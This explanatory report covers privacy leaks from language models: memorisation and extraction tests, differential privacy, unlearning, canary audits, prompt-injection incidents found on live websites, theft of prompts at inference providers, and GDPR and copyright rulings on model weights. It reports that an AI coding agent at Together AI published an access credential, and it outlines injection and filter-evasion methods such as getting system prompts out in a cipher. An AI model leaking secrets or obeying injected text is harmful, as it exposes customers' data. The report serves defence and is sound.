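Google ran the standard 50-token extraction test on about a million training passages. VaultGemma never produced the right continuation, even allowing for differences of up to 10%. Every earlier Gemma model had memorised some passages.

In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi then looked for the passages most likely to be memorised. They chose 14,460 that appear at least five times in the public Pile dataset and whose openings are always followed by the same text there.

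| Model | Exact continuation | Up to 10% different |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | 7.6% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 10.7% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 10.9% | 17.1% |

With five tries per passage, VaultGemma's exact-match rate rose to 9.8%. This is consistent with its privacy guarantee, which doesn't cover text repeated across many sequences. VaultGemma memorised only about 30% less repeated text than Gemma 2, and some of that gap may come from Gemma 2's larger size rather than private training. Developers who use DP-SGD still need to remove duplicates from their training data.

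VaultGemma is also much less capable than an ordinary model of its size. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scored 11.2, compared with 39.8 for Gemma 3 1B and 6.0 for a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters. On HellaSwag, which tests how well a model picks the sensible ending to a passage, it scored 39.1, below both Gemma 3 (61.0) and GPT-2 (47.9). Google estimates that private training today produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier.

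The retailer could avoid most of this loss by starting with a capable ordinary model and using DP-SGD only for the fine-tuning. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) takes this approach with a model that completes programmers' code. Sinha (2026) presented Google's tools for doing the same and for auditing the result in a conference presentation, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*. Private fine-tuning protects the support conversations but not the original model's pretraining data, so the retailer shouldn't describe the whole assistant as private.

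### One person in many records

A differential privacy guarantee for each record weakens when one person contributes several records. By the simplest rule, a guarantee of ε for one record becomes about kε for someone with k records. If ε is 2 for each conversation, a customer with 40 conversations would have an ε of about 80. Tighter calculations exist for DP-SGD, but the protection still falls with each extra record.

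People often contribute very different amounts of data to a training set. In the Enron emails that Chua and colleagues used, the median sender had written two messages and the most prolific had written 5,049. The people who contribute the most therefore get the least protection.

One way to give everyone the same guarantee is to keep at most k records from each person and add enough noise to mask the influence of all k. Another is to draw a batch of people instead of records, average each person's gradients and clip the average. Both methods reduce accuracy considerably. When Chua and colleagues fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model on up to ten emails per sender, its perplexity was 19.5 without differential privacy, 28.5 at ε = 8 and 35.2 at ε = 1.

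Even differential privacy protects only the people who contributed the data. Lukas and colleagues give the example of several people writing about Jane Doe's cancer diagnosis. Differential privacy hides whether any one of them contributed, but the model can still learn the diagnosis from the others. At the retailer, a guarantee for each customer would do little to protect a courier named in 300 customers' complaints.

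NIST has published guidelines to help organisations evaluate vendors' claims about differential privacy. A buyer needs to know ε and δ, and whether they apply to a passage, a conversation or everything from one person.

### Restricting what the model reveals

An output filter compares each reply with a list of private texts and blocks any match. It works for exact copies, but *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) cites research showing that language models often produce near copies instead. In the tests by Diwan and colleagues, Gemma 2 continued 10.9% of the passages exactly, and 23.2% when up to a fifth of the tokens could differ. This suggests that a filter for exact 50-token matches would miss more than half of the continuations in the larger group.

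A filter that allows for small differences from the training text would catch more copied text, but it would miss paraphrases and translations. An attacker can ask for either, just as researchers got system prompts past a filter by asking for them in a simple cipher. The filter may also leak information. If it blocks only text from the training data, an attacker can infer from a blocked reply that the text was there.

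Hiding token probabilities stops attacks that need an exact loss, including LiRA and the ranking of candidate addresses. It doesn't prevent membership tests that use quiz questions, or extraction, which needs only the model's output text. An attacker can also estimate an answer's probability by asking the same question many times and counting the answers, though this is slow for unlikely answers.

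Query limits slow that down further. At 100 messages a day, the 2,300 tries in the earlier one-in-1,000 example would take 23 days. With 50 accounts, they would take less than half a day, so the retailer also has to make accounts hard to create.

Charging for queries may not deter attackers. Lukas and colleagues extracted 23% of the personal details in the court cases by generating about 4 million tokens. At the prices they quote for 2023, this would have cost between $1.60 and $240.

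### Unlearning

A customer may ask the retailer to delete a conversation after the model has trained on it. Removing the conversation's influence from the weights is called unlearning. The most reliable method is to delete the conversation from the dataset and retrain from the original model. This is affordable for a small fine-tuning job but extremely expensive for a large pretrained model, so researchers have proposed adjusting the existing weights instead.

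Deleting one person's data from the training data can expose someone else's. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on text in which many email addresses each appeared once. They extracted some addresses using 25,000 prompts, deleted those addresses from the text and fine-tuned the original model again. The deleted addresses stopped appearing, but the same prompts now produced others. They repeated the process until no more appeared, which happened with the fourth new model.

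Retraining without deleting anything produced fewer new addresses, so random variation doesn't explain the effect. The newly exposed addresses had already been close to extractable in the first model. Adding more people's addresses caused a similar problem, increasing the number the researchers could extract from the original group by as much as 7.5 times.

A model can also reproduce text that it seemed to have forgotten. In one study, some addresses became impossible to extract during continued training, then became extractable again when the new training data contained similar names. Other addresses became extractable for the first time long after the model had trained on them. The researchers found 177 such cases, and all but 10 disappeared when the researchers removed the overlapping text from the later data and repeated the training.

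Borkar and colleagues observed this forgetting in ordinary training and did not test the methods that adjust weights without retraining. But their results are a reason for caution about any method that only makes text harder to extract. The retailer would do better to collect deletion requests, retrain from the original model at regular intervals, and test each new version for leaks.

### Auditing with planted canaries

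Canaries let the retailer test its whole process without exposing a real customer. Shilov and colleagues used a design that it could adapt:

1. Write 1,000 realistic complaints with invented names and random details.
2. Toss a coin for each and add only the heads to the training data.
3. Scrub, deduplicate and train exactly as usual.
4. Use the model's token probabilities to give all 1,000 complaints a membership score.
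5. Check how well the scores separate the heads from the tails.

The coin toss ensures that the two groups differ only by chance, which avoids the flaw that spoiled early membership benchmarks. The retailer should plant some canaries several times with small changes, because real complaints recur that way.

The same test can reveal a faulty implementation of differential privacy. Rearranging the membership limit gives

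ε ≥ ln( (true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate )

Suppose an attack flags 60 of the 500 planted complaints and 5 of the 500 others. Those rates, 12% and 1%, imply an ε of at least ln 12, or about 2.5. If the software supplier promised an ε of 2, either the software has a fault or the result is due to chance, and the retailer would need more canaries to tell which.

A low result for ε is harder to interpret, because the formula gives only a minimum and a weak attack will produce a low figure whatever the true value. A failed extraction does not rule out memorisation either, as *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out.

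Google's test of VaultGemma found no matches in a million passages. If those passages were a random sample, the match rate for such passages is probably below about three in a million. But heavily repeated passages are so rare in a random sample that they hardly affect the result, and Diwan and colleagues found memorisation by testing them directly. The retailer should likewise test for memorisation of its employees' email signatures and information about its most frequent complainants, as well as a random sample of conversations.

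An audit also covers only one version of the model. Later training can make old addresses extractable again, so the retailer would have to repeat the test after every update, using both the earlier canaries and new ones.

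## Which data an organisation exposes, and how it has leaked in practice

An organisation needs to test a model for memorised customer data only if it trains the model on its own records. Many operators run their assistants on a vendor's model without fine-tuning it, and the data at risk then depends on what they connect to the model.

### Four deployments

| Deployment | Data exposed | Main attacks | Access the attacker needs | Who can fix it |
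|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model with no private data | The system prompt and whatever customers type | Direct injection for the prompt; theft of stored conversations | The chat window for the prompt; a break-in for the conversations | The organisation, by keeping secrets out of the prompt; the provider, by securing its servers |
| Model with a retrieval store | Every document the search software can return | Direct injection; membership inference on documents; embedding inversion | The chat window; for inversion, a stolen copy of the embeddings | The organisation, by removing documents or checking who is asking |
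| Agent with tools | Everything the tools can reach | Indirect injection; direct injection if the tools don't check who is asking | A place to put text that the agent will read, or the chat window | The organisation, by restricting the tools; the vendor, if the agent is a bought product |
| Model fine-tuned on the organisation's records | The records used in training | Membership inference, extraction, reconstruction | The chat window for some attacks; token probabilities or weights for the strongest | The organisation, by retraining without the records |

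If the retailer fine-tunes a model on old conversations and then connects it to a document store and an order lookup, all four rows apply at once. Even the simplest deployment handles private data, because customers type addresses and complaints into the chat window without being asked.

An organisation can't always fix a flaw itself. Companies using Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, had to wait for Microsoft to fix EchoLeak. According to a guest commentary for RUSI, a British security think tank, customers may lack the contractual leverage or technical visibility to deal with problems at their suppliers. This matters for every row of the table, because the provider of a rented model receives the whole input, including any order record that the retailer's software adds.

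### Few recorded losses from injection

Security practitioners rank prompt injection as the greatest risk to language-model applications, and it came first again in the 2026 top ten from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. But it would have dropped out of the ten if OWASP had ranked the risks by recorded incidents alone, according to *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026).

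OWASP's explanation is that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Advait Patel, who created a related OWASP project, agrees in an article by the security company ReversingLabs. He says the practitioners' vote measures what they worry about, while incident data measures what has caused harm. Misinformation shows the opposite pattern, ranking seventh but having one of the highest incident counts.

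The same figures fit the view that the danger is overrated. Researchers and security vendors publish many striking demonstrations, which may influence the vote, and criminals may have easier ways to steal data. OWASP's explanation is also hard to test, because it could account for almost any low count.

There is some reason to doubt that defences alone keep the number of recorded thefts low. Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defences in tests, and Copilot remained open to new attacks after Microsoft fixed EchoLeak. It seems more likely that few capable attackers have tried. Some thefts have probably also gone unrecorded, because the victim often sees nothing unusual and a company may discover a leak without learning how it happened.

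If the count is low largely because attackers aren't interested, it could rise quickly once injection becomes cheaper or more profitable than other methods.

### Injected text found on live websites

Google published the results of a search for such attacks in April 2026. Its researchers scanned Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages, for phrases common in injections. They then used Gemini to assess whether each passage was out of place on its page, and people reviewed the results. Most of the initial matches came from articles explaining prompt injection.

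Most of the real injections were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, promotions for a business or attempts to keep AI agents away. One sent agents to a page that never finished loading. Only a few were meant to steal data, and those were mostly crude. Google did not see significant use of the advanced methods that researchers published in 2025. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't say how many there were.

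This scan would miss an injection with unusual wording. Common Crawl also excludes most social media and can't include private email, the channel used in the EchoLeak attack. So the results describe the most visible attempts, which may not be the most dangerous.

*Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives a more alarming account of similar material. The team found 22 techniques for building or hiding injections on live sites. One page advertised military-style glasses with a fake discount and contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a deployed advertisement checker.

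Unit 42 grades severity by the attacker's intent because it has little information about which attacks succeed. It therefore rates a hidden one-line instruction to delete a database as critical, whether or not any agent obeyed it. The team describes injection as "actively weaponized", but its examples show only that people are trying it.

Two other security companies report attempts closer to data theft. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* includes text on live sites meant to steal the keys that programs use to log in to online services. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes attackers sending injections to agent software on decoy servers, trying to make the agents run system commands. The attackers couldn't see the agents' replies, so they used indirect signals to find out whether the commands had run.

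Web scans and decoy servers can't confirm that a customer lost data. An investigator would need logs from the assistant showing that it read the injected text and then sent the customer's record to an outsider.

### Easier ways to get training data

Malicious use of an inference attack would be even harder to detect. Someone testing whether a customer's complaint was in the retailer's training data would send ordinary-looking questions, and no data would go missing. Researchers carried out the best-known extractions, but incident records may not show whether anyone else has done the same in secret.

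Attackers don't need to extract secrets from a model if they can read its training data directly. Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* describes a search of every public dataset on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. The search found 221,303 working credentials, such as passwords and access keys, in 6,003 datasets. One credential gave access to personal information on an estimated 3.7% of the world's population, or roughly 300 million people. An organisation that publishes a dataset should therefore search it for credentials first, even if it also protects the model.

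### Two million prompts with planted secrets

The evidence of theft from companies that run models for others is stronger. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports on a test of these providers by Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company. The team sent about two million prompts containing canary tokens, planted secrets that raise an alarm when someone uses them.

The secrets included web links and keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts. Each secret appeared in only one prompt, so anyone who used it must have got it from that prompt. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026) explains that Dragos could match each use to the prompt, model, route and privacy setting.

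Between July and November 2026, the alarms revealed break-ins at three providers, none of which knew about them until Dragos contacted them. In the largest, thieves stole every test request sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. They got keys from requests that the provider had rejected before a model ran, so they were probably copying requests as they arrived. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that the thieves almost certainly copied real customers' requests too. In some cases, they tried the stolen keys within hours, then searched the accounts for files and more passwords.

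Other people read prompts without breaking in. On one marketplace, individuals offered to run models at the lowest prices and logged the requests they received. One of them, on a home internet connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in to a server with them.

A Chinese AI laboratory, which Dragos does not name, opened secret links from more than half of the test prompts sent to its models. An automated system might have checked the links on arrival, so opening them doesn't prove that anyone kept the prompts. But 24 days after Dragos sent one of the prompts, someone posted its link in a workplace chat, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had told the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy.

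The study is strong evidence that people read prompts they shouldn't have, but it can't measure how often this happens. A thief who copied a customer's address but ignored the planted keys would not have triggered an alarm.

### What providers keep and pass on

Several providers have since disclosed incidents of their own. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, lists three, and NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes another:

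| Provider | What went wrong | What outsiders could read |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent published an access credential | Stored samples of customers' prompts, mostly from four days in June and July 2026 |
| Phala | An attacker took over a server that lacked its full security settings | Requests to one DeepSeek model between 21 October and 8 November |
| Novita | A routing error sent requests to another company, MiniMax | The contents of some requests |
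| NEAR AI | An attacker exploited a flaw in the software that runs its models | Account details of about 100 users, chat histories of 18 agents and requests being processed on 8 November |

These providers all blame ordinary failures, such as a leaked password or a badly secured server, rather than prompt injection. The people affected may never have dealt with the provider directly. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that a breach at the hosting company Fireworks AI exposed chats from Notion, a separate note-taking product.

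The Together AI leak happened because the company had kept prompts. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company had permission to collect the samples for software testing, and that the data the intruder took included five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted. Together has since made Zero Data Retention the default for new accounts. With this setting, a provider is supposed to process each prompt without storing it.

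Zero retention limits how much old data a thief can steal, but it can't protect a prompt that the thief copies on arrival. Some of the requests stolen in the Dragos study had the setting on. The Chinese laboratory also opened the links in about two-thirds of the test prompts marked for zero retention or no data collection. Some of those prompts had gone through American hosting companies that resell the laboratory's models. As Cornelißen explains, a privacy setting binds only the first company to receive the prompt.

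The retailer should also ask whether a provider may train models on its prompts, because deleting a stored copy is much easier than removing an address from a model's weights.

OpenRouter, a gateway that passes customers' requests to outside providers, describes its response to the study in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). It removed three providers and stopped offering zero retention on 125 of its connections to models. OpenRouter says the study found no breach of its own systems, and it plans to run similar tests regularly. Neither company has named the three providers in its findings or said whether they are the same three. Dragos advises customers to choose the provider themselves instead of accepting a gateway's default pool, and to avoid reseller marketplaces.

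Running its own model would keep the retailer's prompts away from outside providers, but the retailer would then have to secure the servers. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers found 36,769 AI services open to the internet, only 2% of which used a standard web login check. Some may have had other protection or held nothing private. Microsoft (2026) has also investigated break-ins to the gateway software that companies install between their applications and model providers. An intruder there may be able to take the company's access keys without sending the model a prompt.

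### A leak without an attacker

Singapore's first reported AI-related data breach came from an AI-written email program and involved no attack or chatbot. Chee (2026), in *Bee Cheng Hiang customers' e-mail addresses exposed*, reports that an employee of a food company asked an AI tool to write a program for sending marketing emails in batches, but didn't ask it to hide the recipients from one another. On 25 April 2026, the program sent emails that each displayed up to 1,000 customers' addresses, exposing more than 95,000 in total.

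The faulty program differed from a correct one by a couple of brackets. The employee had tested the code by checking activity logs, without opening a test email, and nobody else reviewed the work. Singapore's data protection commission attributed the breach to human error and said the AI tool had not malfunctioned. No AI system had processed the addresses, so better defences against injection or memorisation would not have prevented the breach. The company now has at least two employees check each bulk email, and has agreed to send test messages to dummy accounts first.

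### Where to spend effort first

Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Is Getting Smarter. Is Your Supply Chain Keeping Up?* cites a 2025 IBM report in which 13% of organisations reported AI-related breaches, and 97% of those lacked proper access controls for AI. The second figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many organisations without a breach also lacked those controls. The individual incidents are more useful because they show which precautions would have helped.

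The retailer should start by reducing the data that reaches the model. To answer the question about the kettle, the assistant needs the delivery status and the cancellation deadline but not the buyer's full address. If the order lookup leaves out the address, an injected review can't make the assistant reveal it, and a thief at the provider can't copy it from the prompt. An injection filter would help protect the address only from the injected review.

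Next, the retailer can take ordinary security measures, such as limiting each lookup to the logged-in customer, protecting its access keys, finding out which companies receive its prompts and deleting old chat logs. These measures cost little compared with training a more resistant model, and they address failures that have already exposed real data.

The retailer should restrict its staff assistant's tools before launch, even if that means postponing work on less powerful assistants. The first successful attack on the staff assistant could expose every customer's record, so the small number of recorded injection losses does not justify giving an agent broad access.

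The retailer needs to decide early whether to fine-tune on real conversations, because it can't easily remove one after training. If invented examples produce good enough replies, the retailer can avoid this risk altogether and spend its testing budget on the order lookup.

The retailer could also borrow Dragos's method by adding a few invented customers to its order database, each with an email address used nowhere else. Any message to one of those addresses would be a sign that data had leaked from the database or from a company that received it. The retailer could include a different invented customer in the data it sends each provider to narrow down the source.

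## What data protection and copyright law say about leaks from models

If the retailer fine-tunes a model on its 50,000 support conversations, its legal duties depend partly on whether the finished weights are personal data. If they are, the retailer needs a lawful reason to keep and use the model, and customers have rights over the model. Otherwise, data protection law covers only the training conversations and the assistant's inputs and outputs.

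The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the retailer if it sells to people in the EU. The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and it doesn't cover anonymous information.

### When a trained model counts as anonymous

The main European guidance is *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators. The EDPB wrote the opinion at the Irish regulator's request and concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, so regulators have to judge each model separately.

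A model designed to supply personal data from its training, such as one fine-tuned to imitate one person's voice, can never be anonymous. Any other model can be anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone will extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, and very unlikely that queries will produce such data, whether or not the user wanted it. The EDPB says both likelihoods must be "insignificant" but gives no number. Regulators must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account the cost, the time, the available technology and what the attacker may already know.

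The test is strict because the likelihood must be insignificant "for any data subject", so a low average rate of extraction is not enough. If the retailer's model protects 49,999 customers but prints the address of the one who complained 40 times, it fails. The assessment must also cover people with direct access to the model and accidental leaks of the weights. Filtering outputs and hiding token probabilities therefore help less than one might expect. Regulators may, however, accept lighter testing for a model that only employees can reach.

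The EDPB lists attacks that a developer might test a model against: attribute and membership inference, exfiltration, regurgitation (its term for output that relates directly to training data), model inversion and reconstruction. Passing these tests is evidence only that the model resists these attacks. Since membership inference is on the list, a model could presumably fail without outputting anyone's details.

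Regulators also expect records of who tested the model, how, and with what results. They may look at whether the developer used differential privacy and how much training data there was relative to the number of parameters. An 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the retailer's 20 million tokens has 400 parameters per token, which would not help a claim of anonymity. A developer that can't document its claim may breach the GDPR's accountability rule for that reason alone.

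### The Hamburg view

Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) had reached a different conclusion five months earlier in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024). According to *Do large language models store personal data?* (poklaszlo, 2024), the paper's first thesis is that merely storing a language model is not processing under the GDPR, because the model contains no personal data. Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) quotes the commissioner's explanation that a trained model "lacks the necessary direct, targeted association to individuals".

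On this view, the GDPR still covers the system around the model. Digital Policy Alert's *Published HmbBfDI position on nexus between the General Data Protection Regulation* explains that people can ask for access to the system's inputs and outputs, or for their correction or deletion. If the retailer's assistant printed a customer's address, the customer could complain about the reply but would have no claim over the model's weights.

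Hamburg's position is fairly accurate for most training text, since a large model can store almost nothing about the average document. It is much harder to defend for the names and contact details that researchers have extracted word for word. The EDPB's case-by-case test fits this mixed evidence better.

Another German authority, the Baden-Württemberg regulator, was already closer to the EDPB's position in October 2024. According to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*, the regulator noted that a person may be identifiable from numbers that encode data, and that a provider must assess whether outsiders could receive personal data as output. Germany's federal commissioner (BfDI) then opened a public *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models*, with comments due by 31 August 2025.

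Whether data counts as personal has also come to depend more on who holds it. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, is not always personal data for every holder. It depends on whether the holder has reasonable means of identifying the people concerned. The case was not about AI models. If the same reasoning applied to weights, the retailer's model might be personal data for the retailer, which can check any output against its customer database, but not for a stranger who can't tell a real address from an invented one. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing a similar rule into the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package.

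### Using a model trained unlawfully

The retailer needs a legal basis for training on its customers' conversations, and companies often rely on their "legitimate interests". The EDPB breaks this basis down into three conditions. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real; the processing must be necessary, with no less intrusive way to achieve the same thing; and the customers' interests must not outweigh it. The retailer may struggle to show that training on 50,000 real conversations was necessary if a few hundred written by staff would teach the model the house style.

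If a regulator finds that the training was unlawful, it can fine the retailer, restrict the processing or order the retailer to erase the unlawfully used part of the dataset. If erasing only that part isn't possible, the regulator can order the retailer to delete the whole dataset, the model or both, provided this is proportionate. Regulators may consider whether retraining would fix the problem, so a retailer is in a better position if it has kept its training data and the original model.

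More often, the retailer will have bought a model that somebody else trained. If that model retains personal data, the retailer has to make an appropriate check that the developer trained it lawfully. It should ask where the data came from, whether any of it originated in a data breach, and whether a court or regulator has found an infringement. Riskier uses call for a closer check. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to declare that they comply with data protection law, but the EDPB doesn't treat such a declaration as conclusive.

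If a developer trained a model unlawfully but then made it truly anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it, and the earlier breach shouldn't affect a retailer's use of it. The retailer would still have to handle its customers' new messages lawfully. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to claim that their models are anonymous, but the European Data Protection Board warns that asserting this is not enough.

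### Who answers for a prompt injection

Whether a model's weights contain personal data matters little for most prompt injections, because a retailer's order record in the model's input is plainly personal data. The GDPR divides responsibility between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles it on the controller's behalf. The retailer is the controller of its order records. A company that runs the model for the retailer is usually a processor, but it becomes a controller if it uses the prompts for its own purposes, such as training its next model.

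A processor needs the controller's permission to pass data to another company, and must impose the same obligations on that company by contract. If that company fails to meet them, the first processor remains liable to the controller. In principle, these rules solve the problem of a privacy setting that binds only the first provider to receive a prompt, but the retailer can enforce them only if it knows which companies receive the data.

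The GDPR requires both controllers and processors to take security measures appropriate to the risk, considering the state of the art and the cost. It does not mention prompt injection or require perfect security. In a 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the Court of Justice held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that the security was inadequate. But the controller has to prove that its measures were appropriate.

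This suits a weakness that nobody knows how to remove completely. The retailer could reasonably defend itself if an attacker found a new way past a well-trained model and several limits outside the model. It would have a poor defence if its order lookup accepted any order number from any visitor, because the risk was well known and the fix was cheap. An instruction in the system prompt to keep data private would probably do little for its defence, because researchers have often got past such instructions.

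The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to harms such as the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data. The controller must notify its regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, the controller must normally tell the affected people as well. A processor must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay, and the controller must record every breach, including those it doesn't report.

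These are the rules in the GDPR as adopted in 2016. The Digital Omnibus proposal would extend the deadline to 96 hours and require notification to the regulator only when the risk is high, so a company needs to check which version is in force when a breach occurs.

### A stolen order history and a suspected leak

Suppose an injected email makes the AI assistant used by the retailer's staff send 3,000 customers' order histories to an outside address. An employee finds the tool call in the logs at 10:00 on Tuesday. The retailer now knows that a breach has happened and has until about 10:00 on Friday to notify the regulator, even if it doesn't yet understand how the injection worked, though it can send the details in stages.

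The exception is unlikely to apply, because a thief who has customers' names, addresses and recent purchases can write convincing fraudulent messages. Whether the retailer must also tell the customers depends on how serious the consequences could be. Leaked orders for kettles are less dangerous than leaked orders for medical devices, but even a kettle order can reveal the address of someone hiding from a violent partner.

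If the theft happened at the company that runs the model, the retailer's 72-hour deadline normally starts when that company reports it. This helps little if the company hasn't noticed the theft, as with the three providers that Dragos found leaking planted secrets.

A suspected training-data leak is harder to deal with because it may not be real. Suppose a stranger sends the retailer a screenshot that appears to show its assistant printing a customer's complaint and address. Under guidelines from European regulators, a controller is aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that personal data has been compromised. A screenshot may not be enough, since anyone could have faked it, but the retailer has to investigate promptly and can't postpone the deadline by delaying the investigation.

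The retailer should first search the training data for the complaint shown in the screenshot. If the complaint isn't there, the model may have invented it, or it may have come from a retrieval store. If it is there, the retailer can search its chat logs for the same reply, which would settle whether the model leaked it. If the retailer has deleted those logs to limit what a thief could steal, it can still calculate the probability the model assigns to the passage, but a high probability shows only that the leak could have happened.

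If the doubt remains, a cautious retailer would probably send the regulator a preliminary notification and record its reasoning. It would also have to reconsider whether its model is anonymous. A confirmed leak of one customer's address is strong evidence that the weights contain personal data, which affects the retailer's duties to everyone else whose data is in the training set.

Membership inference fits the definition of a breach less easily. An outsider who uses ordinary questions to work out that a customer was in a fraud dataset has learned something private, but the assistant may have worked as its security settings allowed. One could call this an unauthorised disclosure or argue that nobody breached any security. The GDPR's wording doesn't settle the question, and the EDPB's opinion lists membership inference only as something to test for.

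### Erasure when the data is in the weights

A customer who validly asks the retailer to erase a complaint can expect the retailer to delete it from the order system, the chat logs, the retrieval store (including its embeddings) and the fine-tuning dataset. Whether the retailer must also change the model depends on the dispute described above. Hamburg's position is that the weights contain nothing to erase. The EDPB considers that a model that isn't anonymous contains personal data, which people can ask to have deleted if the processing was unlawful, subject to the conditions in the GDPR. A regulator can order the deletion even if nobody has asked for it.

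The EDPB does not say how a developer should remove one person's data from a model. It mentions output filters and techniques that try to suppress personal data after training, but as safeguards beyond what the law requires. Treating a filter as erasure would therefore be risky, because the data stays in the weights.

The GDPR normally gives the retailer one month to tell the customer what it has done about a request, or up to three months if the request is complex. A retailer that relies on retraining to remove the complaint could usually meet the one-month deadline by retraining every month, but not by retraining once a year.

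The retailer can't retrain the base model it bought from a developer. If the customer's address was in that model's pretraining data, only the developer can remove it. In practice, the retailer can filter the output, pass the request to the developer or change models.

### Two copyright rulings on weights

Courts have dealt with a similar question in copyright law, where a company may need permission to store a copy of someone's work. Two rulings issued a week apart in November 2025 appear to conflict.

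| | *GEMA v OpenAI*, Munich, 11 November 2025 | *Getty Images v Stability AI*, London, 4 November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which generate text | Stable Diffusion, which generates images |
| Works | Lyrics of nine German songs | Photographs from Getty's collection |
| Facts about the weights | The court found that they contained the lyrics | Both sides agreed that they stored no visual information from the photographs |
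| Legal question | Did OpenAI reproduce the lyrics? | Did Stability import or deal in an "infringing copy"? |
| Result on the weights | Memorisation is reproduction | The model is not an infringing copy |

GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians, showed that ChatGPT could produce song lyrics almost word for word without internet access. MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI* describes this as proof that the lyrics were in the model's parameters. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* quotes a passage saying that the probabilities of the memorised tokens were "often close to 100%". This means that the model's loss on those tokens, which some inference attacks measure, was often near zero.

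OpenAI relied on an exception that lets companies copy works for text and data mining (automated analysis to find patterns). The court rejected this because a memorised lyric stays in the model after the analysis has ended. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* reports that the court ordered OpenAI to stop storing the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany. The court also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs because, according to Härting's *GEMA wins against OpenAI*, they are largely determined by the model and its training rather than by the user.

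Critics object to inferring what a model's weights contain from what it outputs. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* argues that the evidence showed only what ChatGPT can be induced to produce, and that conclusions about its parameters rested on assumptions. This objection is weak on the facts, because a model without internet access has to get a long, distinctive text from somewhere. Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, makes the better legal point that counting the mere possibility of reconstructing a work as "reproduction" may stretch the term too far. Some passages come out of a model only after hundreds of thousands of attempts, and it would be odd to treat them like a lyric that appears on request.

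In London, Getty dropped its main claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. It was left arguing that the finished model was an illegal copy when it entered the country. The judge accepted that an "article" in the relevant law could be intangible, like software (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*). But she rejected Getty's argument that a model is an infringing copy simply because its makers copied works while training it. She held that the weights "do not store an infringing copy" (quoted in Wiggin, 2025).

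Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* shows that this finding depended on what the parties had agreed about the weights. The judge didn't have to decide what would follow if Stable Diffusion had memorised particular photographs. The two courts applied different laws to different facts, and a British court with evidence like GEMA's could still find that a model contains copies.

Both rulings have been appealed. OpenAI's appeal was still pending in August 2026 (Simmons & Simmons, *GEMA v Suno AI*, 2026). The London judge let Getty appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy" because the point could have far-reaching effects on AI models and other software (Tobitt, 2025). The Court of Appeal was due to hear Getty's appeal in November 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, 2026).

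The Munich court went further on 31 July 2026 in GEMA's case against Suno, whose model generates music. It again held that memorisation is reproduction, this time of six musical works that users could obtain with fairly simple prompts. Conventus Law reports that the court required the parameters to contain at least part of a work's content, not an exact copy. Suno argued that its model was too small to hold its training data. The court replied that GEMA's claim covered only six works and that models tend to retain works that appear often in training. Research on memorisation supports the court on both points.

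The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) says the Suno judgment directly contradicts the Getty ruling. This overstates the conflict, given what the parties in London had agreed. The Suno judgment is also not final, according to GEMA's lawyers at RAUE (2026).

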